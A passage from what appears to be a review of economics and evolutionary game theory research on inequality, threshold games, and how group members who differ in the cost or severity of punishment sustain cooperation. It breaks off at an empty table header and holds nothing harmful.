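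The results from groups of four suggest that group size may also matter. In a pair, withholding in response to a low contribution hurts only the person who gave too little, but in a larger group it also hurts people who contributed. There is good evidence from both group sizes that matching wealth to productivity raises the surplus, but the evidence that it makes people contribute more than misaligned inequality does comes only from pairs.

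### Thresholds and competing ideas of fairness

In the threshold games, each player received a reward of 20 tokens if the group's contributions, weighted by productivity, reached a fixed target. Otherwise the players got no reward and lost what they had contributed. Wang and colleagues set the target so that a group would just reach it if everyone gave half of their endowment.

If the players are equally productive, they need 24 tokens between them. A player should be willing to contribute up to 20 tokens to secure the reward, but not all 24. Any division of the 24 tokens in which neither player gives more than 20 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own contribution. Both players giving nothing is also an equilibrium.

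With endowments of 24 and 24, there are 17 such divisions in whole tokens, and 12/12 is the obvious choice. With endowments of 36 and 12, the poorer player can give at most 12, which leaves only nine. Having fewer options should make coordination easier, but two of them now look fair: equal amounts (12 each) and equal shares of the players' endowments (18 and 6).

| Rich player gives | Poor player gives | Threshold reached | Rich player's payoff | Poor player's payoff |
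|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | yes | 44 | 20 |
| 18 | 6 | yes | 38 | 26 |
| 12 | 6 | no | 24 | 6 |
| 18 | 12 | yes, with 6 tokens wasted | 38 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | no | 36 | 12 |

The rich player earns 6 tokens more when both contribute the same amount than when both contribute the same share of their endowments, and the poor player earns 6 fewer. If each follows the rule that favors them, their contributions fall short of the threshold and both end up worse off than if neither had contributed.

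Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of mismatch in an experiment with 558 people, reported in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*. Pairs with equal endowments reached the threshold about 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were equally productive. Pairs with unequal endowments did worse, and it made little difference whether the richer player had two or three times as much as the poorer one. About a quarter of these unequal pairs settled on giving equal shares of their endowments. Many others gave equal amounts, something in between, or nothing.

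When asked afterwards, participants most often named equal shares as the fair solution. But when unequal pairs missed the threshold, usually either the rich player alone or both players had given less than half of their endowment. The less popular rule benefits rich players, so self-interest probably played a part too.

When players have equal endowments but differ in productivity, giving equal amounts also means giving equal shares, but fairness can conflict with efficiency. Suppose both players have 24 tokens and one is three times as productive. If that player reaches the threshold alone by giving 16 tokens, the pair ends up with 72 tokens in total. If each gives 12, the total is only 64, but both earn the same. In the 2023 experiment, pairs typically chose equal contributions and gave up the extra tokens.

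The 2026 experiment added the aligned and misaligned treatments, and unequal endowments lowered the success rate in both. Many pairs gave too much or too little in the first few rounds. Under aligned inequality, giving half each was still the most common pattern, although the group would have needed fewer tokens if the rich player had given more. In a substantial minority of pairs, only the rich player contributed. Groups of four with unequal endowments did badly in every round, so repetition did not solve their problem. (The other three two-player threshold treatments reuse data from 2023, so the two papers are not independent evidence on unequal endowments alone.)

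Inequality can also make coordination easier if it singles out one solution. Suchon and Théroude's overview of other games includes two experiments on the best-shot game, in which only the largest single contribution counts. Groups with unequal endowments tended to coordinate better, because most rich participants agreed that they should be the ones to contribute. Coordination in threshold games therefore seems to suffer from having two plausible rules rather than from inequality itself.

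### Rich and poor facing a shared risk

Another threshold game, the collective-risk dilemma, is a common model of climate policy. Players try to reach a joint target, and if they miss it, each may lose everything they have kept. In *Climate policies under wealth inequality*, Vasconcelos, Santos and colleagues (2014) modelled this dilemma in a population of rich and poor players, who each contribute either a fixed fraction of their endowment or nothing.

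Let f be the fraction of their endowment that players contribute, and p the probability of losing everything if the group misses its target. If a player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the target, a player with endowment e keeps (1 − f)e by contributing and (1 − p)e on average by not contributing. Contributing is therefore better whenever p is greater than f, whatever the player's endowment. However, a rich player's contribution is larger, so it is more likely to decide whether the group reaches the target.

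The model's outcome depends on homophily, here the tendency of players to imitate mostly others of their own class. According to Hauser and colleagues' summary, inequality can promote cooperation in the model, but only if rich and poor players imitate each other.

This condition should be treated with some caution because wealth is a fixed trait. If rich players contribute, poor players may copy them only because they are rich, much as the leaves of a star network copy its hub. Real governments would presumably not do this, since they can tell whether another country is doing well because of its policy or because its economy is large.

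Later models make the role of homophily less clear. In *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, Pacheco and Santos (2024) let the risk depend on the success of past mitigation. The population then spends most of its time in a low-risk state in which most rich countries cooperate. In *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025), homophily can even prevent a catastrophe if the environment starts in a poor state. Rich countries in that model usually have an incentive to carry on as before, and homophily allows poor countries to agree on a different course, provided they can afford it.

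Experiments on shared targets have also had mixed results. According to Suchon and Théroude's overview, inequality reduced contributions in an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues (2011), but did not reduce efficiency in one by Waichman and colleagues (2021). In a third, by Brown and Kroll (2017), it raised contributions in one of three treatments and had no effect in the others. The degree of inequality cannot explain these differences, since it was lowest in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, where inequality reduced contributions. They also found that communication helped unequal groups reach the target, which makes sense if such groups struggle because their members disagree about how much each should give.

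The burden can be uneven even when a group succeeds. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports an experiment in which poorer participants contributed significantly more than richer ones, sometimes twice as much. These figures are shares of endowment, since Suchon and Théroude list the experiment among those in which the rich gave more in absolute terms. Inequality did not make these groups less efficient.

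None of these experiments settles whether the imitation model is right, because participants decided how much to give to their own small group, while the model's conclusions depend on who copies whom in a large population.

### A learning model fitted to the data

Wang and colleagues used their 2026 data to examine what participants wanted. In their learning model, each player's contribution depends on what the partner gave in the previous round, and players revise their strategies by introspection. Players also dislike unequal contributions, and the model has separate weights for their dislike of giving different amounts and of giving different shares.

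For proportional returns, the model fits best with a weight of 0 on equal amounts and 14 on equal shares. Suppose both players have a productivity of 1.6, and the poor player gives all 12 tokens. A rich player who gives 12 of 36 tokens instead of all 36 ends up with 4.8 more tokens, but the two shares then differ by two thirds, which the rich player dislikes as much as losing 9.3 tokens. So matching the poor player's share is the better choice even in a single round.

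Wanting to match the other player does not by itself produce cooperation, because two players who both give nothing also match. When Wang and colleagues left reciprocity out of the model, its players no longer contributed as much as the participants had.

In threshold games, participants gave little or no more when their partners had just given more, and sometimes gave less. A player who gives more may allow the partner to give less. The best fits for these games put weight on both equal amounts and equal shares, but many combinations fit about equally well. Using one pair of weights for all ten two-player treatments fits less well and predicts too much success in threshold games with unequal endowments.

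The fit is limited evidence for the model because, for each type of game, Wang and colleagues chose two weights and a selection intensity to match only five numbers, the average surplus in each treatment. The model also reproduces many patterns it was not fitted to, such as how contributions differ between rich and poor, and this is more informative.

The outcome also depends on where players start. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested the replicator equation on their threshold data. When every possible contribution was equally common at the start, the equation predicted that nobody would contribute in the treatments with equal productivity, and that only the more productive player would contribute in the others. Both predictions were wrong. When they started it from participants' first-round contributions, it predicted the most common final outcome in all five treatments. The replicator equation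 can describe how people adjust, but it does not explain the expectations they bring to the game, which largely determine the final outcome.

The finding about proportional returns holds for both American online workers and Chinese students. The threshold results of Wang and colleagues come only from students at one university, and people elsewhere may well have different ideas about whether the rich should contribute the same amount as the poor or the same share of what they have. The experiments on aligned inequality used only one unequal division, three to one, so they did not test the prediction that aligned inequality becomes harmful when it is too large.

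In every treatment, the players also knew how productive everyone was. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to find this out before matching wealth to productivity, and could get it wrong. In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, giving three quarters of the endowment to the more productive player raised the surplus by 11 percentage points compared with equal endowments, while giving it to the less productive player lowered it by 21. If people behaved the same way under uncertainty, whoever divided the money would have to identify the more productive player correctly about 65 per cent of the time to do as well as an equal split.

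## Punishers who differ in cost and severity: an evolutionary model

A supervisor can usually discipline a free rider at less risk and with greater effect than a new employee can. Most models of peer punishment ignore such differences. de Weerd and Verbrugge (2011), in *Evolution of altruistic punishment in heterogeneous populations*, let players differ in both the cost and the severity of their punishment. They found that differences in severity alone have little or no effect on whether cooperation lasts, while differences in cost make cooperation easier to maintain. When players differ in both, the outcome depends on whether those who punish at low cost also punish severely.

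### A game that players can refuse to join

The model is a voluntary public goods game with four strategies: defectors, ordinary cooperators, punishers, and loners, who stay out of the game.

In the usual version of such a game, loners receive a small fixed payoff whatever the others do. Suppose this payoff is 1, with G = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. A loner earns less than each member of a fully cooperative group, who gets 2, but more than defectors among themselves, who get 0. Loners can therefore displace defectors, who can displace cooperators.

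Cooperators can return once most people are loners, because the groups that still form are small. If S people take part, contributing changes a player's own payoff by c(r/S − 1), which is −0.4 for five participants, zero for three and +0.5 for two. In a group of two, even a selfish player does better by contributing. Cooperators then do well, more people join, the groups grow, and free riding becomes profitable again.

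According to EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion*, a web page with interactive simulations, the option to stay out repeatedly restarts cooperation but cannot sustain it. Punishment, though threatened by second-order free riders, can sustain it. Each time nearly everyone has become a loner, the population may go through the cycle again, or punishers may take over and remain dominant for a long time.

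De Weerd and Verbrugge divide the players into two classes, which can differ in their cost of punishing and in how much their punishment harms its target. Class appears to be fixed. An interactive demonstration of the model, which shares the paper's title, *Evolution of altruistic punishment in heterogeneous populations*, includes outcomes in which everyone contributes but the players with a high cost of punishment never punish. These players have changed their behaviour but kept their high cost. If imitators copied the cost as well, the high-cost class could die out.

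The model has two settings, an infinite well-mixed population and a lattice. Players in the well-mixed population never meet the same person twice, while each player on the lattice belongs to the usual five groups. De Weerd and Verbrugge compare the well-mixed population to the organisation of ants and other social insects, and consider the lattice closer to how social norms develop among people who know one another.

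### Why severity alone changes little

The calculations from here to the end of the lattice discussion use illustrative numbers that do not come from the model. They leave out loners and assume that half the players belong to each class. As in the earlier examples, a player gains 0.4 by defecting.

Suppose every act of punishment costs 0.15, but one class of punishers imposes a fine of 0.15 and the other 0.45, for an average of 0.3. The size of the fine does not affect the punisher's payoff, so severe and weak punishers in the same position earn the same. Neither class has more reason to give up punishing, and defectors keep meeting both about equally often.

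In a single group the difference can be decisive. One severe punisher is enough to deter a defector and one weak punisher is not. Two punishers are enough unless both are weak. But in a well-mixed population a player uses the same strategy in many random groups, so only the average matters. If a share p of the population punishes, a defector expects to lose

4 × p × 0.3

This reaches 0.4 when a third of the population punishes, exactly as it would if everyone imposed a fine of 0.3.

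### Why differences in cost help

Suppose every fine is 0.3, but punishing has a cost of 0.05 for one class and 0.25 for the other, an average of 0.15. Punishers' payoffs are lower than those of ordinary cooperators by the cost of punishing, so punishment dies out five times as fast in the high-cost class.

This can preserve punishment for longer in the population as a whole. Suppose that nearly everyone contributes, nine in ten players are punishers, and defectors turn up only occasionally. If players imitate successful members of their own class, the replicator equation shows how many acts of punishment each remaining punisher can carry out before fewer than a third of the population punishes:

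- With a cost of 0.15 for everyone, about 19.
- With costs of 0.05 and 0.25, about 30.

By the end of the second case, two thirds of the cheap class still punish and almost nobody in the expensive class does. (The advantage depends on having many punishers to begin with. If only half the players punish at the start, the figures are 4.6 and 4.9.)

The model of de Weerd and Verbrugge produced the same division of labour. Most punishers came from the class with the lower cost, and fewer punishers were needed to deter selfish behaviour. A lower cost cannot make a fine hurt more, so the saving must come from what punishers themselves earn. If everyone who doesn't punish is a defector, punishers earn at least as much as defectors when

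4p × fine − 4(1 − p) × cost ≥ 0.4

The table applies this condition to four kinds of punisher. The third column gives the number of punishers in a group of five whose combined fines exceed 0.4.

| Who punishes | Cost and fine | Punishers needed to deter in one group | Share of the population at which punishers match defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 0.15 and 0.30 | 2 | 56% |
| Cheap class, average severity | 0.05 and 0.30 | 2 | 43% |
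| Cheap class, severe | 0.05 and 0.45 | 1 | 30% |
| Cheap class, weak | 0.05 and 0.15 | 3 | 75% |

At 43 per cent, punishers in the low-cost class can do as well as defectors. A defector already expects to lose 0.51 in fines, so members of the high-cost class do better by contributing than by defecting, and they need not punish.

### When the cheap punishers are severe or weak

De Weerd and Verbrugge found that the benefit of unequal costs is greater when the players who punish at low cost also punish severely. In the illustration, one punisher in a group is then enough, and the share of punishers needed to match defectors falls to 30 per cent.

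The reverse combination, in which the low-cost class is weak, made cooperation harder to maintain in the well-mixed population. The last row of the table suggests why. The low-cost class makes up only half the population, so it can never supply the required 75 per cent. Even if all its members punished, a defector would expect to lose 4 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.3, less than the 0.4 gained by defecting. Deterring defectors therefore also requires punishment by the severe class, whose members have the most to gain by leaving punishment to others.

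The last two rows have the same average cost and average fine as a population where the classes are matched the other way round. These averages are therefore not enough to predict whether punishment works, because it also matters which players have the low cost.

That limit of one half exists only because class is fixed. If players could copy the low-cost, weak form of punishment, it could spread to the whole population, and a defector would then expect to lose 0.6. Copying could therefore restore deterrence in this example, although it would also allow weak punishers to replace severe ones.

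On the lattice, combining low cost with low severity did not make cooperation harder to maintain. There are two likely reasons. First, low-cost punishers can be common in one neighbourhood without being common overall. If the classes are scattered at random, 31 per cent of players have at least three low-cost neighbours. Three of these weak punishers impose a total fine of 0.45, which is enough to deter a defector in that group. Second, high-cost punishers incur no cost when no defectors are nearby, so those inside a cluster of contributors have no disadvantage. In a well-mixed population, all punishers meet defectors equally often, so high-cost punishers cannot avoid the extra cost.

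The ratio of severity to cost is also a poor summary of a punisher's strength. A punisher with a cost of 0.05 and a fine of 0.15 does three units of harm per unit of cost, as does one with a cost of 0.15 and a fine of 0.45. But by the condition above, the first kind does as well as defectors only when it makes up 75 per cent of the population, while the second needs only 42 per cent. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), a model in which all punishers are alike, also varies cost and impact separately instead of reporting only their ratio, because the cost alone determines how far punishers fall behind, while the impact enters directly into total welfare.

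### Mild, moderate and severe punishers of crime

When players can copy how severely others punish, mild punishers may displace the severe ones who were limiting free riding. Perc and Szolnoki (2015), in *A double-edged sword*, found this in an inspection game, a simple model of crime in which players meet in pairs. A criminal takes an amount called the temptation from an ordinary person. A criminal who meets a punisher gains the same amount but pays a fine of 1. The punisher bears an inspection cost in every encounter, even with non-criminals, and receives a reward for each criminal it meets.

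The players occupied a square lattice, typically 600 × 600. Each played with its four neighbours and imitated them by the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. The inspection cost was 0.5 throughout.

With only one type of punisher, the three strategies can coexist in a cycle. Ordinary people earn more than punishers because inspecting lowers a punisher's payoff, punishers defeat criminals, and criminals exploit ordinary people. A higher reward for punishers can therefore increase the number of ordinary people, who never receive it. The reward helps punishers spread, and ordinary people, as second-order free riders, benefit from the punishers' efforts.

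Perc and Szolnoki then divided punishers into mild, moderate and severe types, who bear one third, two thirds or all of the inspection cost. Their fines and rewards scale in the same proportion. Players who imitate a punisher also copy its type.

The payoffs show what each type can achieve. In the table, a lone criminal has four neighbours, all punishers of the same type, whose other neighbours are also all punishers of that type. The full reward is 1.5, as in the main simulations.

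| Type of punisher | Cost per encounter | Fine | Payoff of a punisher beside the criminal | Criminal's payoff at temptation 0.5 | at 0.7 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.67 | 1.47 | 2.27 |
| Moderate | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Severe | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −1.20 | −0.40 |

At a temptation of 0.5, the criminal earns more than its neighbours if they are mild punishers but less if they are moderate ones. Moderate punishers should therefore be able to eliminate crime, and in the simulations they defeated criminals very efficiently.

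But moderate punishers also had to compete with mild ones. When there is no crime, a moderate punisher loses 1.33 over its four encounters and a mild one loses 0.67. Under the Fermi rule, a moderate punisher that compares itself with a mild one therefore copies it with a probability of 0.79. In runs that started with only criminals and these two types of punisher, the mild punishers drove out the moderate ones, and crime rose to about 46 per cent. The mild punishers acted as second-order free riders even though they did punish.

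At a temptation of 0.9, the opposite happened. Mild punishers spread through areas that held only moderate ones, but mixtures of criminals and moderate punishers then displaced mixtures of criminals and mild punishers. Crime settled at about 40 per cent. At 0.7, both types of punisher survived and crime was only about 27 per cent, lower than at either of the other temptations. Perc and Szolnoki explain this as a division of labour, in which moderate punishers reduce the criminals' earnings while mild punishers remain competitive because punishing reduces their own earnings less.

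In the full model with all three types, the population went through six changes of composition as the temptation rose:

1. Ordinary people, criminals and mild punishers gave way to criminals and mild punishers.
2. Moderate punishers joined them.
3. The mild punishers died out.
4. Severe punishers joined the criminals and moderate punishers.
5. The moderate punishers died out.
6. The severe punishers died out too, leaving only criminals.

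Crime could fall as the temptation rose, but only in the ranges where two types of punisher coexisted. When only one type was present, crime always rose with the temptation.

Variety among punishers helped them displace ordinary people, who survived over a much narrower range of temptations than with uniform punishment. For almost all temptations, there were also more punishers in total. But many of them hardly punished, so their number is a poor measure of success. Crime was lower than with uniform severe punishment only when the temptation was low, and it was higher over a large part of the range. Punishers of different types did not eliminate crime at any temptation.

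The low figure of 27 per cent therefore shows only that two coexisting types of punisher do better than the single types that survive at other temptations, not that a mixture does better than severe punishment at the same temptation. Across the whole range, uniform punishment mostly does better.

These results seem to conflict with the lattice results of de Weerd and Verbrugge, where low-cost, weak punishers did no harm. Besides differing in whether traits are copied or fixed, the two models differ in when punishers bear the cost. Peer punishers bear it only when there is a defector to punish, but punishers in the inspection game bear it in every encounter, so severe punishers decline even where they have eliminated crime. The inspection game is a better model of a police force, which costs money even when there is no crime, while peer punishment better describes neighbours who complain only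 when something happens.

### Punishment between two subsets of a population

Players may also differ in whom they can punish. In *Punishment in bipartite societies*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide an infinite well-mixed population into two subsets, A and B. Members of both subsets play together in randomly formed groups, but contributors punish only defectors from the other subset, as when managers discipline staff and staff retaliate against managers. Membership is fixed, and the two subsets can differ in both the cost and the severity of their punishment. Every contributor punishes, so there are no second-order free riders.

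Universal defection is always stable in this model if r is below G. Full cooperation is also stable if the expected fine exceeds the gain from defecting in both subsets. A defector in A has only the punishers in B to fear, so its expected fine in a fully contributing population is

(G − 1) × (share of B) × (fine imposed by B)

The same expression with A and B exchanged applies to defectors in B.

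In one case that Feng and colleagues analyse, contributors in A pay 0.1 to impose a fine of 0.4, while those in B pay 0.2 to impose a fine of 0.2. The contributors who pay less to punish therefore also impose the larger fine, the combination that helped most in de Weerd and Verbrugge's model. The table gives the expected fines for groups of five and the multiplication factor r above which full cooperation is stable. Feng and colleagues considered the cases in the first and last rows, and the middle two follow from their formula.

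| Share of the population in A | Expected fine for a defector in A | Expected fine for a defector in B | Full cooperation stable above r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 2.6 |
| 33% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.96 | 3.4 |

Increasing the number of severe punishers can make cooperation harder to sustain. As A grows, defectors in B face heavier fines than are needed to deter them, while defectors in A meet fewer people who can punish them, because severe punishers in A cannot punish members of their own subset.

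Feng and colleagues' formulas support the conclusion that punishment works best when the two subsets have equal total power to punish. This differs slightly from their own conclusion, that symmetry between the subsets makes punishment effective. The two expected fines always add up to four times the average fine per head of population, so the lower fine is highest when the two are equal, which requires equal total power. If A punishes twice as severely as B, the best arrangement has twice as many people in B, and full cooperation is then exactly as stable as with equal subsets and the same average fine.

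To show the harm from asymmetry, they compared several cases over time with r = 3, 40 per cent of the population in A, and 75 per cent of A and 67 per cent of B contributing at the start. Cooperation lasted when both subsets had costs of 0.2 and fines of 0.4. They then reduced the fine imposed by B and the cost paid by A, and cooperation eventually collapsed in both subsets.

Lowering one subset's fine in this comparison changes the average fine as well as the balance between the subsets. The collapse also depends on the starting point. In the most unequal case, B's fine is 0.2 and A's cost is 0.05, but a defector in A would still expect to lose 0.48 if everyone else contributed. Full cooperation therefore remains stable, and by the model's equations a population would reach it if 90 per cent of each subset contributed at the start. Asymmetry makes cooperation easier to lose in these examples,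 but it doesn't lead inevitably to universal defection, as Feng and colleagues state.

### Punishing half the defectors

Feng and colleagues also report that symmetric punishment between subsets promotes cooperation better than punishment of all defectors when fines and r are low. The equations for the infinite population do not support this if the cost and the fine are the same in both systems. With r = 3, a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.3, contributors who punish every defector need to make up half of the population to earn more than defectors. If they punish only defectors in the other subset, and the subsets are equal, they need to make up three quarters.

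The discrepancy comes from how the comparison counts contributors. It compares the critical number of contributors in one subset, which can never be more than half of the population, with the critical number in an entire uniform population. Counting both subsets doubles the first number. The system that punishes every defector then has the lower threshold whenever r is below G and the cost and fine are equal.

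Separate calculations for finite populations provide better evidence for an advantage. In these, punishment between subsets led to more cooperation when the fine was small relative to the cost of punishing, and to less when it was large. The reason may simply be that the restriction halves the amount of punishment. If contributors and defectors are equally common and punishing costs more than the fine, contributors lose more from punishment than defectors do, so punishing less often helps contributors. If the fine is much larger than the cost, punishing less often helps defectors. Feng and colleagues argue that reduced costs alone do not explain the benefit, but they did not compare their model with a uniform population in which each contributor punishes a random half of the defectors.

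Total payoffs were higher with punishment between subsets at every ratio of fine to cost. This is also what less frequent punishment would tend to produce. As *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* points out, peer punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished player, and nobody receives what they lose. Dividing players into subsets can therefore raise welfare even where it lowers cooperation, as it did in the finite population when fines were large.

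## Experiments in which group members differ in their power to punish

Groups punish more reliably if one member can punish more cheaply than the rest, when a single act of punishment is enough to stop a free rider. Giving one member a more powerful punishment has little effect on the group's contributions and earnings when fines add up, as they do in most public goods experiments. This looks like the pattern that de Weerd and Verbrugge found in their model, but the experiments differ from the model in ways that make the two less comparable.

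### Groups in which everyone has the same power

In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (2008), Egas and Riedl varied how much punishment costs the punisher and how much it takes from the person punished. Cooperation lasted only when the cost was low and the impact high. But participants also earned the least under those conditions, because punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced.

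How much people punished depended strongly on the ratio of punishment's cost to its impact. This ratio was a poor guide in the earlier examples with two classes of punisher, where every act of punishment had a fixed size. In experiments like these, people choose how many punishment points to buy, so the price of imposing a given loss matters more.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds, and the cost and impact of punishment. They ran pairs of games that were identical except that only one game in each pair allowed punishment, with 7,100 participants in all. In the first and larger set of designs, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale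 where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody does.

The effect of punishment varied widely around the average, cutting earnings by 44 per cent in some settings and raising them by 43 per cent in others. In a second set of 20 designs, which Alsobay and colleagues chose at random and repeated 8 to 12 times each, the effect ranged from a loss of 44 per cent to a gain of 29 per cent. The best predictor of whether punishment would raise earnings was whether players could talk to each other. Neither the cost nor the impact of punishment was among the six most predictive features.

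Both studies varied the game, but everyone in a group faced the same cost of punishing and had the same impact. The results therefore provide a baseline but no evidence about groups whose members differ.

### The volunteer's dilemma

If a neighbour plays loud music at night, one complaint may stop it, but everyone on the street would rather somebody else complained. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. One person's action is enough to give each of n people a benefit U, and anyone who acts loses a smaller amount, K.

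A player who acts gets U − K for certain. A player who doesn't act gets U if someone else does and nothing otherwise. Acting is therefore better whenever the chance that someone else acts is below

1 − K/U

If the players are alike and can't communicate, nothing tells them who should volunteer. In the only equilibrium in which they all behave alike, each acts with a probability p that leaves the others indifferent. This requires the chance that none of the other n − 1 players acts to equal K/U:

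(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = K/U

With three players, a benefit of 70 and a cost of 30, p is 0.35. In 28 per cent of cases nobody acts, and in another 28 per cent two or three people pay the cost when one would have been enough.

If the cost rises to 40 for two of the three players, those two do better by holding back. At the old probabilities, each player has a 57 per cent chance that someone else will act. That chance left a player with a cost of 30 indifferent, but a player with a cost of 40 should act only if it is below 43 per cent. Once the two weaker players hold back, the third can expect no help and gains 40 by acting. The group ends up with one volunteer, the player with the lowest cost.

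With unequal costs, there is also an equilibrium in which each player randomly chooses whether to act. Oddly, the strong player acts least often, 13 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent for each weak player, because each player's probability has to keep the others indifferent between acting and not acting. This equilibrium is unstable because if the strong player acts slightly more often, the weak players do better by not acting, which gives the strong player still more reason to act.

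Even with unequal costs, it is also an equilibrium for one particular weak player always to volunteer, since nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. However, everyone can see who the strong player is, whereas the two weak players are alike, so nothing indicates which of them should volunteer.

### A small difference in cost

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment*, studied this situation in an experiment with 120 people in groups of four. According to the University of Oxford's account of the study, *How communities effectively punish antisocial behaviour* (2013), each player had 140 tokens, and one randomly chosen member could take 70 from each of the other three. Each victim then decided, without consulting the others, whether to pay to reclaim the money for everyone.

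When reclaiming the money cost each of the three victims 30 tokens, each victim reclaimed it 35 per cent of the time, which is the equilibrium rate. If their decisions were independent, at least one victim tried to reclaim it in about 73 per cent of cases. When the cost was 30 for one victim (the strong player) and 40 for the other two, the strong player alone reclaimed the money in 83 per cent of cases.

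The researchers also varied the penalty for the thief. In groups with a strong player, introducing a penalty of 40 tokens reduced stealing by as much as a penalty of 120 did in equal groups. Punishment was more reliable in groups with a strong player, but the expected penalty was still smaller. It was about 33 tokens, compared with 87 in equal groups, if victims acted as often as they did without a penalty. Thieves seem to have cared more about whether someone would punish them than about the expected penalty.

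The weak players are second-order free riders and, as in the evolutionary models, they earn more than the punisher, keeping 70 tokens when the strong player keeps 40. But a strong player who stopped punishing would get nothing back as long as the others still didn't punish, so free riding on the punisher is part of a stable division of labour.

That stability depends on how players learn. A strong player who imitated the highest earner would copy the weak players and lose 40 tokens. Under introspection dynamics, however, a strong player would have no reason to stop punishing.

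### Whether the strong player needs to profit

In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) asked whether the strong player still acts when punishing costs more than it recovers. The 216 participants played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed after every round. A thief could take 50 from each of the others. Reclaiming the money cost less than 50 in half of the treatments and more than 50 in the other half, where a selfish victim would never do it. From round 16, a thief also lost 60 if anyone punished them.

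| Costs of the three victims | Thefts that someone punished | Thefts that exactly one person punished | Stealing rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 25, 35, 35 | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| 55, 55, 55 | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 55, 65, 65 | 60% | 53% | 41% |

Many people punished even when they were certain to lose money by it, so money was not their only motive. But unequal costs made punishment more frequent and less wasteful, whether or not punishing was profitable. Groups with punishment costs of 55, 65 and 65 deterred theft about as well as groups with equal costs in which punishing was profitable.

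The inequality arose because two players paid more to punish than members of the corresponding equal group did, while the strong player paid the same. Punishment was more expensive on average, yet it became more common. Strong players' own costs cannot explain why they punished more often, so the explanation must lie in what they expected from the others or in a feeling that punishing was now their job.

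In larger groups, each person has more others who might punish in their place. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, compared groups with two and five victims, using the same benefit of 50 and costs of 25 and 35. With equal costs, the individual punishment rate fell from 47 per cent with two victims to 24 per cent with five, whereas the theory predicted a fall from 50 to 16 per cent. Because people in the larger groups punished more than predicted, the chance that at least one of them punished hardly changed. The individual rates imply that this chance was about 72 per cent with two victims and 75 per cent with five.

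Strong players punished 88 per cent of the time in the smaller groups and 73 per cent in the larger ones. In the last five of the 15 rounds without a penalty, these figures were 90 and 84 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Przepiorka and Diekmann suggest that people in larger groups took longer to realise that one member was the obvious volunteer. They looked for this trend only after their original prediction had failed, so it needs a separate test.

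Better punishment did not always mean less theft. With the penalty in place, there was less theft in unequal groups than in equal ones when there were five victims, but not reliably less when there were two.

Przepiorka and Diekmann also propose that central institutions of punishment could have grown out of arbitrary differences in strength. The experiments support only a small part of that idea, because the strong player could use the advantage only to recover stolen money for everyone, while a strong person outside the laboratory may use it for other purposes.

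### One powerful member in a public goods game

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, gave one member of a four-player group, who could also free ride, more power to punish than the others. In each round, the players decided how much to contribute, saw what the others had given, and could then buy punishment points. Each point cost its buyer one unit of the game's currency, but the stronger player's points took more from the target than those of the other three. Four treatments varied the degree of inequality, and in two others all players had equal power.

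Nikiforakis and colleagues saw reasons why unequal power might help or hurt cooperation. A strong player may be able to discipline free riders alone and is an obvious choice to do so. But the comparison held average power constant, so making one player stronger meant making the others weaker, which left the strong player with less to fear. Suppose that, in a group of four, a punishment point from the strong player takes 6 from its target and a point from anyone else takes 2. If every other member spends one point on a free rider, a weak free rider loses 10 and a strong one loses 6. In a group with the same average power but equal members, every point takes 3, so any free rider loses 9.

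Unequal groups cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average power, and were as efficient. Within the unequal groups, strong players punished more than weak ones and contributed similar amounts, yet earned more, presumably because they lost less to other people's punishment.

The result on contributions is the least secure. In a working paper with the same title, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2007) reported that strong players contributed less than weak ones. Both versions report that strong players punished more and that overall outcomes were similar in equal and unequal groups.

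Differences in power were a less clear guide to who should punish here than in the volunteer's dilemma. One likely reason is that no single act solved the problem. Players could contribute any part of their endowment, several people could punish the same free rider, and each extra punishment point did more harm. A weak player therefore could not conclude that the strong player had already done enough. Diekmann and Przepiorka likewise note that, without communication, players seem to find it harder to coordinate punishment through differences in cost when its effects add up.

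The game also had only one punishment stage per round, so a player could not retaliate before the next round. This matters when applying the result elsewhere. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) point out in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* that in many two-player games, people who punish finish with less than those who don't, and that the value of punishment is most doubtful where retaliation is possible.

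### Equal power and different backgrounds

Members may also differ in ways unrelated to strength that affect whom they punish. *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* (Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 36 groups of four at Leiden University. In half of the groups, all four members studied the same subject, either psychology or pedagogy. The other groups had two students of each subject, and everyone could see who studied what.

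In each round, players kept or contributed 20 units, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Every group played 20 rounds with punishment and 20 without. Each unit spent on punishment took three from the target, whoever the punisher was.

| Group | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment |
|---|---|---|
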